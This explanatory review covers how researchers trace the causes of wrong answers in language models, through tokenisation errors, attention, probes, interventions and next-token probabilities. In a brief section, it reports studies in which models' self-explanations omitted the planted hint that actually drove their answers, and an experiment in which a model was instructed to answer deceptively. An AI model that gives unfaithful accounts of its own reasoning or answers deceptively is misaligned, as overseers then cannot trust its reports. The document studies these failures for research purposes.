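# Locating the causes of wrong answers in large language models: tokens, probabilities and attention

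## How a language model produces an answer, and what counts as locating an error

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a question, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, a separate rule picks one piece, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Wrong answers come from the same procedure as right ones and often read just as fluently. Locating the cause of a wrong answer means finding the point in the procedure where a change would have corrected the answer. That point may be where the text is split into pieces, where the network does its computation, where the rule picks the next piece, or in something the model wrote earlier.

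Researchers look for the causes of wrong answers from outside the model, by changing prompts and settings, and from inside, by measuring and editing the network's internal vectors. The inside work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations. It requires access to the model's weights, so most of it is done on open models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using short or artificial tasks. These models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

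### From a question to the next token

Take the prompt "The capital of France is", and suppose that a model continues it with " Lyon". The example is fictional, numbers included.

Before the network runs, a fixed procedure called a tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words, digit groups or symbols. The network therefore works with tokens rather than letters. The tokeniser would probably split "The capital of France is" into "The", " capital", " of", " France" and " is", with each space belonging to the word after it. Every token has a number in the model's vocabulary, and that number selects a row, called the token's embedding, from a table of learned vectors. The embedding does not record where the token appears in the text, so the original transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, adds a positional encoding to it (van Duijn, van der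 Meer and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models*).

Each token position then carries a vector up through a stack of layers. A layer does not replace the vector; it adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream: the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. Each layer makes two additions. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, and leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, they are

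h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

where h is the vector entering the layer and h″ the vector leaving it. Much of the work on tracing errors depends on this arithmetic. Because the final vector is a sum, a researcher can split it into the contributions of individual components and ask which of them pushed towards the wrong answer. The split is approximate, since the rescaling depends on the whole sum.

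Attn stands for a set of attention heads working in parallel. An attention head copies information from earlier positions to the current one. From the vector at the current position t it computes a query, and from the vector at each available position s a key and a value, using three learned matrices:

qₜ = W_Q hₜ,  kₛ = W_K hₛ,  vₛ = W_V hₛ

The dot product of query and key measures how well they match. A function called softmax turns the matches into attention weights that are positive and sum to 1:

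A(t, s) = exp(qₜ·kₛ / √d) / Σᵣ exp(qₜ·kᵣ / √d)

d is the length of the query and key vectors. Without the division by √d, long vectors would give very large dot products, which would hurt training. The sum runs over positions up to and including t; a mask sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero. The head then takes the weighted average of the values, Σₛ A(t, s) vₛ, multiplies it by a fourth matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at t. Queries and keys determine where the information comes from, while values and the fourth matrix determine what is added. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are separable. A head can therefore fail in two ways, by putting its weight on the wrong position or by copying something unhelpful from the right one.

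In the example, the model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, which started as the embedding of " is". A transformer with no layers could use only that token, so the best it could learn would be which tokens commonly follow " is". Attention heads have to bring in information from " capital" and " France".

The feed-forward layer, also called an MLP, transforms each position's vector without looking at other positions:

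MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

W₁ expands the vector, typically about fourfold. The function σ is simple and nonlinear; in the original transformer, it sets negative numbers to zero. W₂ then returns the result to the original length. According to Barez and colleagues, heads mainly route and combine information across positions, while feed-forward layers often retrieve facts. If so, the link between France and its capital is more likely to be stored in the feed-forward layers. They also warn that large networks represent the same information redundantly in many places, so there may be no single layer that holds the fact. Recent models use variants of both components, but this outline still applies.

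After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into a logit, a raw score, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns logits z into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose " Lyon" has a logit of 6, " Paris" has a logit of 5, and there are no other tokens. Since e⁶ is about 403.4 and e⁵ about 148.4, the probability of " Lyon" is 403.4/551.8, or about 0.73, and that of " Paris" is about 0.27. The odds are about 2.7 to 1, which is e raised to the difference between the logits. Including the rest of the vocabulary would lower both probabilities but leave these odds unchanged, so the difference between two logits is a convenient measure of an error. The logit margin is the logit of the correct token (" Paris") minus the logit of the wrong token (" Lyon"), here −1. It is negative whenever the network gives the wrong token a higher probability than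 the correct one.

The decoding rule uses these probabilities to pick the next token. A rule that always takes the most probable token gives " Lyon" every time, while a rule that draws at random in proportion to the probabilities gives " Paris" in about 27 runs out of 100. The chosen token is added to the text. If it is " Lyon", the computation runs again on "The capital of France is Lyon", and this repeats until the rule picks a special token that marks the end. " Lyon" is now input like any other token, so a following sentence about the city on the Rhône would fit the text even though the answer is wrong.

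The same wrong answer can therefore have different causes. If the two logits were swapped, so that " Paris" had the higher probability, random sampling would still produce " Lyon" 27 percent of the time. Correcting what the network has stored about France makes sense if it gives " Lyon" the higher probability, but not if " Lyon" was just an unlucky draw.

### Measuring how much a stage matters

Boman (2026), in *Understanding LLM Failures*, formalizes this separation of stages by modeling a language model in use as a deterministic multi-tape Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on several tapes. Separate tapes hold the input characters, the tokens, the vocabulary, the model's parameters, its activations (the internal vectors), the probability distributions and the output text, so a failure can be assigned to a stage. For example, trouble with counting letters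 starts between the first two tapes, because splitting text into tokens hides the characters. In this model, writing out reasoning helps because the output tape then holds intermediate results that later steps can read.

A simple way to put a number on a stage's part in an error is stage sensitivity, the fall in the error rate when a researcher alters that stage:

S = E(baseline) − E(intervention)

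E is the error rate on a set of questions, and S is how much E falls when we change a single stage and rerun the rest of the pipeline. If a model misses 30 of 100 questions before the change and 12 after it, S is 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18.

There are four kinds of intervention. The first changes how the input is encoded, for example by putting spaces between the letters of a word so that the tokeniser treats them separately. The second overwrites an activation vector partway through the network. The standard technique for this is activation patching, which takes the replacement vector from another run. The third changes how tokens are selected, for example by choosing the most probable token instead of sampling. The fourth changes the generated text, for example by correcting an intermediate step before the model continues.

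An S of 0.18 does not mean that the stage got 18% of the questions wrong, because stages interact. Suppose that spacing out the letters removes 25 of the 30 errors and that, in a separate test, having the model write out its steps also removes 25. The two sensitivities add up to 0.50, although the error rate was only 0.30. Many of the errors must have needed both an awkward encoding and a lack of intermediate steps, so removing either condition was enough to prevent them, and neither stage is their single root cause.

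A change to an early stage alters every later one. New tokens, for example, change the embeddings, the attention weights and the logits. So if editing the prompt fixes an answer, the edit may have repaired a bad encoding, or it may have let the computation avoid a weak component twenty layers later. Selection happens after the network has finished, but changing it tests that stage in isolation only for a single token. In a longer answer, choosing a different token changes the text from which the model computes everything that follows.

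A change in the error rate is also a net figure, because it combines wrong answers that were corrected with right answers that were broken. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested a repair on eight models that had to keep track of which of six items went with which. A probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from internal vectors, estimated the right pairing. Whenever that estimate differed from the model's output, the repair pushed the model's activations towards the estimate. Accuracy rose by 0.168 on average, but the repair preserved only 64 to 97 percent of the answers that each model had already got right, depending on the model. A positive sensitivity can therefore hide a fair number of newly broken answers, which would be visible if repairs and breakages were reported separately.

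Boman's paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Stage sensitivity is only a definition, and the numbers have to come from other studies, most of which measure something slightly different.

### Correlation, decodability and intervention

What they measure falls into three kinds of evidence, which papers do not always keep apart.

A correlation with errors is the easiest evidence to obtain. A researcher records a quantity such as the attention weight on " France" over many right and wrong answers, and finds that it is lower in the wrong ones. That may be good enough for a warning system, but it doesn't show whether the low weight caused the errors or whether difficult questions produce both.

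Information is decodable from a model's internal vector if a probe can predict it from that vector. A probe is usually linear, meaning that it multiplies the vector by a learned matrix and adds a constant to produce its prediction. Suppose a probe recovers "Paris" from the fifteenth layer of a model that goes on to write " Lyon". The information was present at that layer, but later layers may not have used it. Barez and colleagues note that a vector can contain leftovers from earlier processing that later layers never use. A powerful probe may also compute the property from unrelated signals. To guard against this, researchers usually run a control task, in which they train the same kind of probe on random labels and report how much more accurate it is on the real ones. Low accuracy does not prove that the information is absent, because the probe may be too simple for the form in which the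 network holds it.

Intervention evidence comes from changing something and running the model again. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, classify evidence using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. Correlation and decodability are on the bottom rung, association, and interventions are on the second. Evidence from a lower rung is not enough to support a claim on a higher one. The third rung is for counterfactuals about a single case, such as why the model got a particular question wrong. Changing a vector on that prompt can answer the question for that run, but extending the answer to other prompts requires further assumptions.

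The internal features that best reveal whether a statement is true can differ from those that most affect the model's answer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, factual statements to label true or false and instructed it to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses an internal vector as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. They ranked the features by how closely they lined up with a probe for truth, and again by how sensitive the model's True/False margin was to them. The two rankings shared only about 12 percent of their top features. Deleting features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27 percent of the answers, compared with 6 percent for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1 percent for random ones. On statements not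 used for the ranking, the first two figures were 12 and 8.5 percent, so the order of the groups is better supported than the size of the difference.

In that experiment, deleting the features flipped the model's answers on 90 of a set of 800 statements, 86 of them from True to False, and accuracy did not rise. The stage sensitivity of those features would therefore be zero or negative, even though deleting them changed answers. A component can be a cause of the model's output even if simply deleting it does not make the output more accurate.

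Different kinds of evidence can also conflict. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) compared each layer's sensitivity to perturbations with the causal effect of patching that layer. In two models the correlation was strongly negative, so selecting layers by sensitivity would have tended to pick those where patching had the least effect.

Interventions need controls because almost any edit to a network changes its output somewhat. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, edited a model's activations along a direction fitted to represent a misleading hint in the prompt and found a sizeable effect. A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76 percent of that effect, so only the remainder can count as evidence about the hint. An edit that has no effect supports an even weaker conclusion, because the information may travel by another route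 or the edit may have missed it.

### Why not ask the model?

Asking a chat model to explain its own mistake is less work than tracing the error, but the explanation may not give the actual cause. The model generates it in a further run of the network, on a text that now contains the wrong answer. This run does not necessarily draw on the computation that produced the answer, and the network can generate a plausible reason from the answer alone.

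Eftekharizadeh tested models' explanations of their answers against a cause known in advance. Each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions appeared with and without an opening sentence claiming that a domain expert had judged a particular wrong option to be correct. The sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three open models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Eftekharizadeh then asked the models why they had chosen it. For three of the four models in the study, the explanations attributed the choice to the expert in at most 1.8 percent of items, and for the fourth, in 6.4 percent.

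Larger models can produce more impressive explanations of their mistakes without having better judgment. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six frontier models to identify a teenager's writing, then gave them the correct answer and asked them to explain their reasoning. DeepSeek V4's explanations were the most self-critical, with some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of 114, but its guesses were also the most influenced by the stereotype.

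Self-explanations do carry some information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gave them to other models to help them predict the first model's behaviour, and for the best-performing models the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. However, predicting how a model tends to behave does not identify the stage at which a particular answer went wrong. Barez and colleagues recommend using self-reports to generate hypotheses for other methods to test. If an explanation names a sentence in the prompt as the reason for the answer, a researcher can test this by deleting the sentence and running the question again.

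## Errors that begin with how text is split into tokens

The tokeniser, which is separate from the network, is the first stage that can cause a wrong answer. Developers usually build it first, often from a smaller or different collection of text, then train the network on the tokens it produces. Errors can start when the tokens suit the task poorly, or when the input contains tokens that were rare in the network's training data.

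### Byte-pair encoding

Most current models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens. The merging starts from bytes, the units in which computers store text. In plain English text, each character is one byte.

Suppose the training text contains "cat" five times, "cats" three times and "hat" four times. The vocabulary starts as the letters a, c, h, s and t. The pair a–t occurs 12 times, c–a 8 times, h–a 4 times and t–s 3 times, so the first merge creates the token "at". After a recount, c–at is the most frequent pair, with 8 occurrences, so the second merge creates "cat". The third creates "hat". If training stops there, the vocabulary has eight tokens: the five letters, "at", "cat" and "hat".

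To encode new text, the tokeniser splits it into letters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. The word "chats" starts as c, h, a, t, s. The first merge joins a and t, giving c, h, at, s. The second joins c and at, so it does not apply here because h separates them. The third joins h and at, giving c, hat, s. The network therefore receives the token for "hat", though the word is unrelated to hats, and has to learn what the three tokens mean together.

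A tokeniser always splits the same text into the same tokens, which researchers call the text's canonical tokenisation. Other sequences of tokens can spell the same text, as c, h, at, s spell "chats", but they hardly ever appear in the network's training data. The token "at" stays in the vocabulary even though it never occurs in the encoded training text, because every instance of it has been merged into "cat" or "hat". Most tokenisers also cut the text at spaces before merging, so a token can begin with a space but cannot span two words.

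### Digit groups and long addition

Many tokenisers split long numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. Grouping from the right would give 1, 234 and 567, as commas do. When grouping starts from the left, the value of a group depends on how many digits follow it. For example, "123" stands for 1,230,000 in 1234567 but 12,300,000 in 12345678. Other tokenisers give each digit its own token.

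In the Google study *AI-rithmetic* (February 2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues looked for traces of this grouping in addition errors. They asked models "What is A + B? Write just the answer", with 100 random pairs of numbers at each length from 1 to 100 digits. As the numbers got longer, accuracy fell well below 100 percent for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. That version still made mistakes when it did not use the tool or miscopied the result.

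Two faults accounted for most of the errors. In a misalignment, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had been shifted sideways. The sum of 555555 and 123456 is 679011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5679006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched such a shifted sum, which would happen by chance about 0.002 percent of the time. The other fault is a wrong carry in a column whose digits add up to exactly 9 or 10. For example, an answer of 39 for 14 + 15 includes an extra carried 1, while an answer of 20 for 14 + 16 is missing one.

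| Model | Digits per token | Errors explained by the two faults | Most common misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | up to 3 | 87.9% | 3 digits |
| GPT-4o | up to 3 | 77.5% | 3 digits |
| GPT-5 | up to 3 | 62.9% | shifts in both directions |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 92.4% | 1 digit |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 60.4% | 1 digit |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 55.6% | 1 digit |

The researchers inferred the number of digits per token for Claude and Gemini from how the token count grows with the length of a number. In every model except GPT-5, the most common shift is the length of one full token, as if the model were off by one token. GPT-5 was also more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, a length at which its tokeniser leaves no shorter group at the end.

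However, the models with single-digit tokens, which have no uneven groups, misaligned more often overall. This suggests that uneven groups are not the main cause. Bie and colleagues suggest that long tokens may help with alignment, perhaps because there are fewer to track, and that the leftover short group cancels part of the benefit.

Tokenisation also does little to explain the carry errors, which made up most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes. These look like independent random failures. If so, a model that gets each borderline carry wrong with probability p gets all n of them right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 0.74 when p = 0.02 and n = 15. The researchers took problems with exactly 15 borderline carries, typically about 75 digits long, and counted how many of these carries each model got right before its first carry error. The counts were often close to the formula's predictions,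 and closest for Gemma 3 27B, although several models were more reliable than predicted at the last carry.

Accuracy also depends on the particular digits. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested three versions of a model, saved at different stages of its later training, on shorter additions. The models got 96.8 to 100 percent right when a carry ran through every column, but only 65.6 to 73.8 percent when the digits looked likely to produce a long chain of carries but did not. The long chains may have been easy because they were regular.

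Models with different tokenisers also differ in other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the tokeniser's effect. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the same model throughout and changed only how digits were grouped into tokens. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, 1,000 addition and subtraction problems with ten-digit numbers. Accuracy was 36.5 percent when digits were grouped from the left, as usual, and 70.2 percent when they were grouped from the right, a stage sensitivity of 0.337. Grouping was therefore a cause of many of this model's errors, though almost 30 percent of its answers were still wrong with grouping from the right.

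Newer models have replaced all those in the Google study, and nobody appears to have published a repeat on current ones. The closest is *LLM Mental Math*, an informal multiplication test updated in June 2026. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each scored 35 out of 35, which included getting 987,654,321 × 123,456,789 right all five times. Multiplying nine-digit numbers is harder than adding them, so the newer models have clearly improved at arithmetic. It is unknown whether they still misalign numbers of 50 or 100 digits.

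### Glitch tokens

A token that is in the vocabulary but almost absent from the network's training text can cause strange output. The best-known example of these "glitch tokens" is " SolidGoldMagikarp". *GlitchMiner* (2024), which presents a method for finding them, lists repetitive, nonsensical and unrelated responses among their effects.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, trace the problem to differences between the text used to train the tokeniser and the text used to train the network. GPT-J and Phi-2, which use GPT-2's tokeniser but were trained on other data, had 200 and 103 confirmed under-trained tokens, compared with 49 and 67 in two sizes of GPT-2. GPT-NeoX, whose tokeniser and network were trained on the same dataset, had 10. Some of these tokens are left over from merging, like "at" in the example above. GPT-2's vocabulary, for example, includes " TheNitrome",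 a fragment of the username "TheNitromeFan".

The network's weights show which tokens it has rarely seen. In many models, training changes a token's input embedding only when the token appears in the text, apart from a routine shrinking of all weights called weight decay. The embedding of a rare token therefore stays near its small starting value or shrinks towards zero, and its length gives it away. Other models use one table for both input embeddings and output scores, and there every training step changes every row. Tokens that are never the right answer all get pushed in a similar direction. For these models, Land and Bartolo average the rows of some tokens known to be unused, giving a vector u, and compute each token's cosine distance from it:

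C(i) = 1 − (Eᵢ · u) / (‖Eᵢ‖ ‖u‖)

Eᵢ is the token's row in the table, and a token with a small distance is a suspect. The next step is to prompt the model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2 percent of tokens. A token is confirmed as under-trained if the model never gives it a probability of 1 percent or more. In OLMo, an open model, this test confirmed 175 of 993 candidates. Checking all 49,575 tokens found only 16 more. Across models, confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1 to 1 percent of the vocabulary.

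Broader definitions give much higher numbers. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, call a token a glitch if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters, and they found that 12 to 20 percent of the vocabulary met this definition in ten models. The repetition test alone flagged 11,733 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B, about 9 percent, while Land and Bartolo had confirmed 556 in the closely related Llama 3 8B. Most of the 11,733 were probably not rare in training. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) also suggests this, because its repetition tests flagged more than 2 percent of the tokens in three real-world datasets, and tokens that common in ordinary text are unlikely to be rare in training.

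Tang and colleagues could often fix these failures, whatever their cause, by changing the encoding. For each glitch token, they searched for another sequence of tokens that spells the same text and substituted it before the input reached the network. After the substitution, 85.10 percent of the glitch tokens passed all three tests. On more practical tasks, such as answering questions about a name containing a glitch token, average accuracy across five models rose from 45.2 to 67.8 percent. The remaining errors must have had other causes or needed a better substitute.

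A cruder repair, deleting the merge rules that produce glitch tokens, fixed 37 to 41 percent of them in two models. But it also broke 6 to 10 percent of the normal tokens, and the total number of failures rose. One deleted rule had produced the glitch token "rastructure", which the tokeniser also needed to build "Infrastructure".

Strange output alone is weak evidence of a glitch token. Tang and colleagues cite a case in Claude Opus 5, but the post they refer to, *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, suggests instead that the model took the prompt, "see the below" followed by a dash, as unfinished and continued it.

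### Prompts that end inside a token

A prompt made entirely of well-trained tokens can still lead to a wrong prediction if its text stops partway through a longer token. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, gave a small Llama model the text " natural language processin". The model assigned the obvious next letter, "g", a probability of only 0.002. In training, the tokeniser had always encoded " processing" as a single token, so the separate pieces " process" and "in" were evidence that the word was not "processing". The low probability was therefore reasonable given the tokens, even though it was wrong for the text.

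English prompts that end with a complete word and no trailing space usually avoid the problem. Chinese has no spaces between words, and 14 to 25 percent of its word boundaries fell inside a token, depending on the tokeniser. In code, where tokenisers merge runs of punctuation, the figure was above 50 percent for every tokeniser except Gemma's.

Xu and colleagues measured the damage with a trivial task. They gave a model a sentence or a piece of code to repeat, along with the beginning of the repetition. This beginning stopped at a natural boundary that was inside a token. For comparison, they also cut it back to the previous token boundary. The results for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, were:

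| Accuracy | Chinese | German | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut back to a token boundary | 93.9% | 89.5% | 88.5% |
| Ending inside a token | 15.4% | 16.4% | 5.1% |
| Ending inside a token, with token healing | 99.1% | 83.2% | 94.1% |
| Ending inside a token, with ByteSampler | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Token healing removes the last token of the prompt and makes the model generate it again, allowing only continuations that match the removed text. Removing one token is not always enough, which is why the method did less well in German. ByteSampler considers every valid token sequence that could cover the prompt, which takes about one extra run of the network per prompt. Without these repairs, larger models did no better than smaller ones, and sometimes did worse. The researchers suspect that larger models have learned the tokeniser's usual splits more thoroughly.

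The problem mainly affects code completion and other uses in which the model continues the user's text. In a chat, special tokens separate the question from the answer, so the answer always starts at a token boundary. A simple test for the problem is to remove the last few characters of the prompt and see whether the model now writes them and continues correctly.

### Typos and single characters

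A typo can turn one familiar token into several unfamiliar ones. The Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" means "day count". If the space is in the wrong place, Llama 3.2's tokeniser produces "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı", so "gün", the word for "day", is no longer a token.

To measure how much the choice of tokeniser matters, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026), in *TokSuite*, trained 14 models of about a billion parameters with the same architecture, starting values and mix of training data, but with different tokenisers. They tested them on simple questions that most of the models could answer, and on versions that native speakers had altered in realistic ways. The score is the share of its original accuracy that a model loses:

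(accuracy on original − accuracy on altered version) / accuracy on original

Typos, spacing errors and similar noise reduced the models' accuracy by 15 percent in English and 21 percent in the other four languages. Decorative Unicode letters reduced it by 53 percent. Averaged over all types of change, the loss ranged from 17 percent with the TokenMonster tokeniser to 27 percent with Tekken. Larger models did only slightly better. Among three models with the Llama 3.2 tokeniser, the loss was 26 percent at 300 million and 1 billion parameters and 22 percent at 7 billion.

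Fragmentation is probably only part of the reason for these losses. ByT5's tokeniser splits all text into single bytes, so a typo changes only a few tokens. The model with this tokeniser still lost 14 percent of its accuracy to noise in English and 18 percent in the other languages, only slightly less than average. Misspelt text seems to be harder for these models however it is split. The comparison is imperfect because every model trained on the same number of tokens, and single-byte tokens hold much less text. The ByT5 model trained on about 100 gigabytes, while the one with Gemma 2's tokeniser trained on 471. The tokenisers also differ in several ways at once, so Altıntaş and colleagues cannot say which feature makes TokenMonster robust.

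Models also make errors on correctly spelt text when the task depends on single characters, and counting letters is the best-known example. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) covers ten more practical tasks, such as masking digits in phone numbers and reading a game board drawn in text characters, where one token may cover several squares. Models that write out long reasoning did much better. At finding diagonal lines of five stones on a board, DeepSeek-V3 scored 30 percent and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 81 percent, but R1 used about six times as many tokens on the board-reading task. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 42 percent at low reasoning effort and 97 percent at high. Its tokeniser was the same at both settings, so the encoding made the task harder but not impossible.

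The network also retains information about individual characters. Hou and colleagues trained a linear probe on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to predict how often each character occurs in a string. The probe's score rose sharply within the first two or three layers and was far above that of a probe trained on shuffled labels. Yet the same model scored zero at reconstructing a text from a record of keystrokes, even though it had information about the characters.

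### Changing the tokens without changing the text

The most direct test for a tokenisation error is to give the model the same text split into a different valid token sequence. The characters and the weights stay the same, so any systematic change in accuracy must come from the encoding and its effects on later stages. The regrouped digits and the repaired glitch tokens are examples of this test.

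Zheng and colleagues applied it to 20 benchmarks, splitting the prompts either at random into smaller valid tokens or into single characters. Accuracy fell less than one might expect, given that the models had never seen such sequences in training. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4 percent of its original performance with random splits and 90.8 percent with single characters. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept 87.7 and 79.4 percent, and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct kept 73.1 and 62.0 percent.

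On some tasks, Llama did better with the unusual tokens. Splitting the prompt into characters raised its accuracy at identifying what a piece of code does from 68.6 to 82.9 percent, and at inventing phrases to fit an acronym from 49.7 to 57.4 percent. Its normal tokens were evidently limiting its performance on these tasks.

This robustness has limits. Before instruction training, models responded to character-level prompts with garbled text, such as "I aam glade tio hear". They could still repeat a strangely split word almost as well as the instruction-trained versions. But neither kind of model could reliably tell such a word from a real misspelling, so Zheng and colleagues think the earlier versions were imitating apparent misspellings in the prompts.

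English is also a favourable case. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) repeats the test in 27 languages. Random splits reduced accuracy by an average of 23.7 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, 11.4 percent for Qwen3-8B and 9.9 percent for Gemma-3-12B. Accuracy fell more in languages that the normal tokeniser already breaks into many pieces.

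When splitting the same text into different tokens corrects an answer, the original split was part of the cause, at least in that run. It may not be the whole cause, because the new tokens also change every later stage of the computation. When two answers are almost equally probable, almost any change can flip the result. The number of possible splits also grows exponentially with the length of the text, so trying enough of them may turn up one that works by luck. A reasonable control is to split unrelated words in the same prompt just as finely and see how often that corrects the answer.

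A new split that does not improve the answer is weaker evidence than one that does, because the model's unfamiliarity with the split may cancel any benefit. The test also requires control over the tokens, but most commercial chatbots accept only text. Putting spaces or commas between characters is a common substitute, but it changes the text as well as the tokens.

The test also cannot show what the network would have learned with a different tokeniser. Finding that out requires training a new model for each tokeniser, as in *TokSuite*, and so far researchers have done this mostly with small models.

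## What next-token probabilities reveal about an error

Next-token probabilities are the evidence about an error that takes the least extra computation to obtain, because the model calculates them anyway. They show how strongly the model favoured the wrong token and what it might have written instead.

### Four measurements

A token's log-probability is the natural logarithm of its probability. It is 0 when the probability is 1 and falls as the token becomes less likely. The log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so anyone who can see the log-probabilities can calculate the logit margin.

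A token's rank is its place in the vocabulary when the tokens run from most to least probable. Entropy measures how widely the probabilities are spread:

H = −Σᵢ P(i) ln P(i)

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is zero when one token has all the probability, and ln n when n tokens share it equally.

Suppose that two models both continue "The capital of France is" with " Lyon". The numbers are again fictional.

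| | Confident error | Uncertain error |
|---|---|---|
| " Lyon" | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| " Paris" | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| " Marseille" | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| " Nice" | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Logit margin | −2.71 | −0.15 |
| Entropy | 0.41 nats | 1.34 nats |

" Paris" has rank 2 in both cases, but the errors suggest different causes. In the first, something pushes the model strongly towards " Lyon", perhaps a false association from training or a misleading sentence in the prompt. Sampling again from the model's probabilities would give " Paris" only 6 times in 100. In the second, the entropy is close to 1.39 nats, the maximum for four tokens. The model may lack the fact, or the prompt may be unclear. A small change could flip the answer, and the decoding rule matters a lot, since random sampling would give " Paris" 30 times in 100.

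When many next tokens are reasonable, as after "My favourite city is", a good model should spread its probability over them, so high entropy is not in itself a fault. The margin depends on which two tokens a researcher compares. With suitable pairs, it can distinguish formatting errors from binding errors, in which the model attaches the wrong item to a name.

### The first token of an answer

In short factual answers, much of the model's uncertainty is at the first token. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested 16 open models, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, on answering questions without consulting documents. They always selected the most probable token as output. In Llama-3.1-8B, entropy was highest at the first token of the answer and dropped sharply after it. Some drop is inevitable because the start of a name limits how it can continue. But first-token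 entropy also predicted whether the answer would be right almost as well as average entropy over the whole answer. Entropy at the second and third tokens was much less informative.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well entropy predicts wrong answers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. First-token entropy had an AUROC of about 0.6 to 0.85, depending on the model and the set of questions. With all the English questions pooled, the highest AUROC was 0.83, for Llama-3.1-70B, which means the right answer would have the higher entropy in about one pair in six.

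That is only a correlation. To test whether the first token causes errors, Sok and colleagues started the model's response with the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue, a method they call First-Token Cueing. Their main results exclude single-token answers, since the cue would be the whole answer. On the English questions, the cue corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors, and at least 40 percent in all but the three weakest models. Larger models made fewer errors, but the cue corrected about the same share of them.

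For Llama-3.1-8B, the cue corrected 46.3 percent of 4,628 errors but also made 5.5 percent of the previously right answers wrong. Together, these rates give a stage sensitivity of about 0.14.

Several controls show that the content of the cue matters. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model, by 22.7 percentage points on average. In two Llama models, Sok and colleagues also tried the most probable token that did not match the correct answer. This token lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points on questions where the correct token raised it by 9 to 23. A neutral opening, "Given the question, my answer is:", changed the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by less than one point.

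The cue worked best when the correct first token had already been a strong candidate. These are averages over the 16 models:

| Original rank of the correct first token | Corrected by the cue | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 7.4% |
| 2–5 | 65.5% | 21.6% |
| 6–50 | 50.7% | 30.0% |
| 51–1,000 | 37.5% | 27.4% |
| Above 1,000 | 30.3% | 13.6% |

When the right token ranked first, the model had already started correctly and went wrong later, so the cue added nothing and the few corrections are presumably random variation between runs. The cue still corrected 30 percent of errors when more than a thousand tokens had been more probable than the right one.

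The cue probably leaks information, since longer cues helped more. A model told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without having stored the fact.

Sok and colleagues answered the objection with a crossed-cue test. They took questions for which the correct first token was not among the model's likely candidates, and paired questions that had the same type of answer. If the answers in a pair are Paris and London, the model gets each question twice, once with the start of "Paris" and once with the start of "London". The main comparison used only starts to which the model had originally assigned similar probabilities, within a factor of 2.7. If the cue were only a hint about spelling, the model should continue both starts with equal confidence.

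Either cue changed most of the answers. However, in all four models tested, the continuation had lower entropy after the correct start in 60 to 67 percent of questions, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The models therefore held some information about the right answer even when they gave its first token little probability. Sampled reasoning also supports this conclusion. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote out its reasoning 16 times, at least one attempt was right for 77 percent of the errors that the cue could correct, compared with 59 percent of all its errors. Neither result shows whether a model had this information on a particular question, because with a preference of only 60 to 67 percent, many correct answers could still be lucky guesses.

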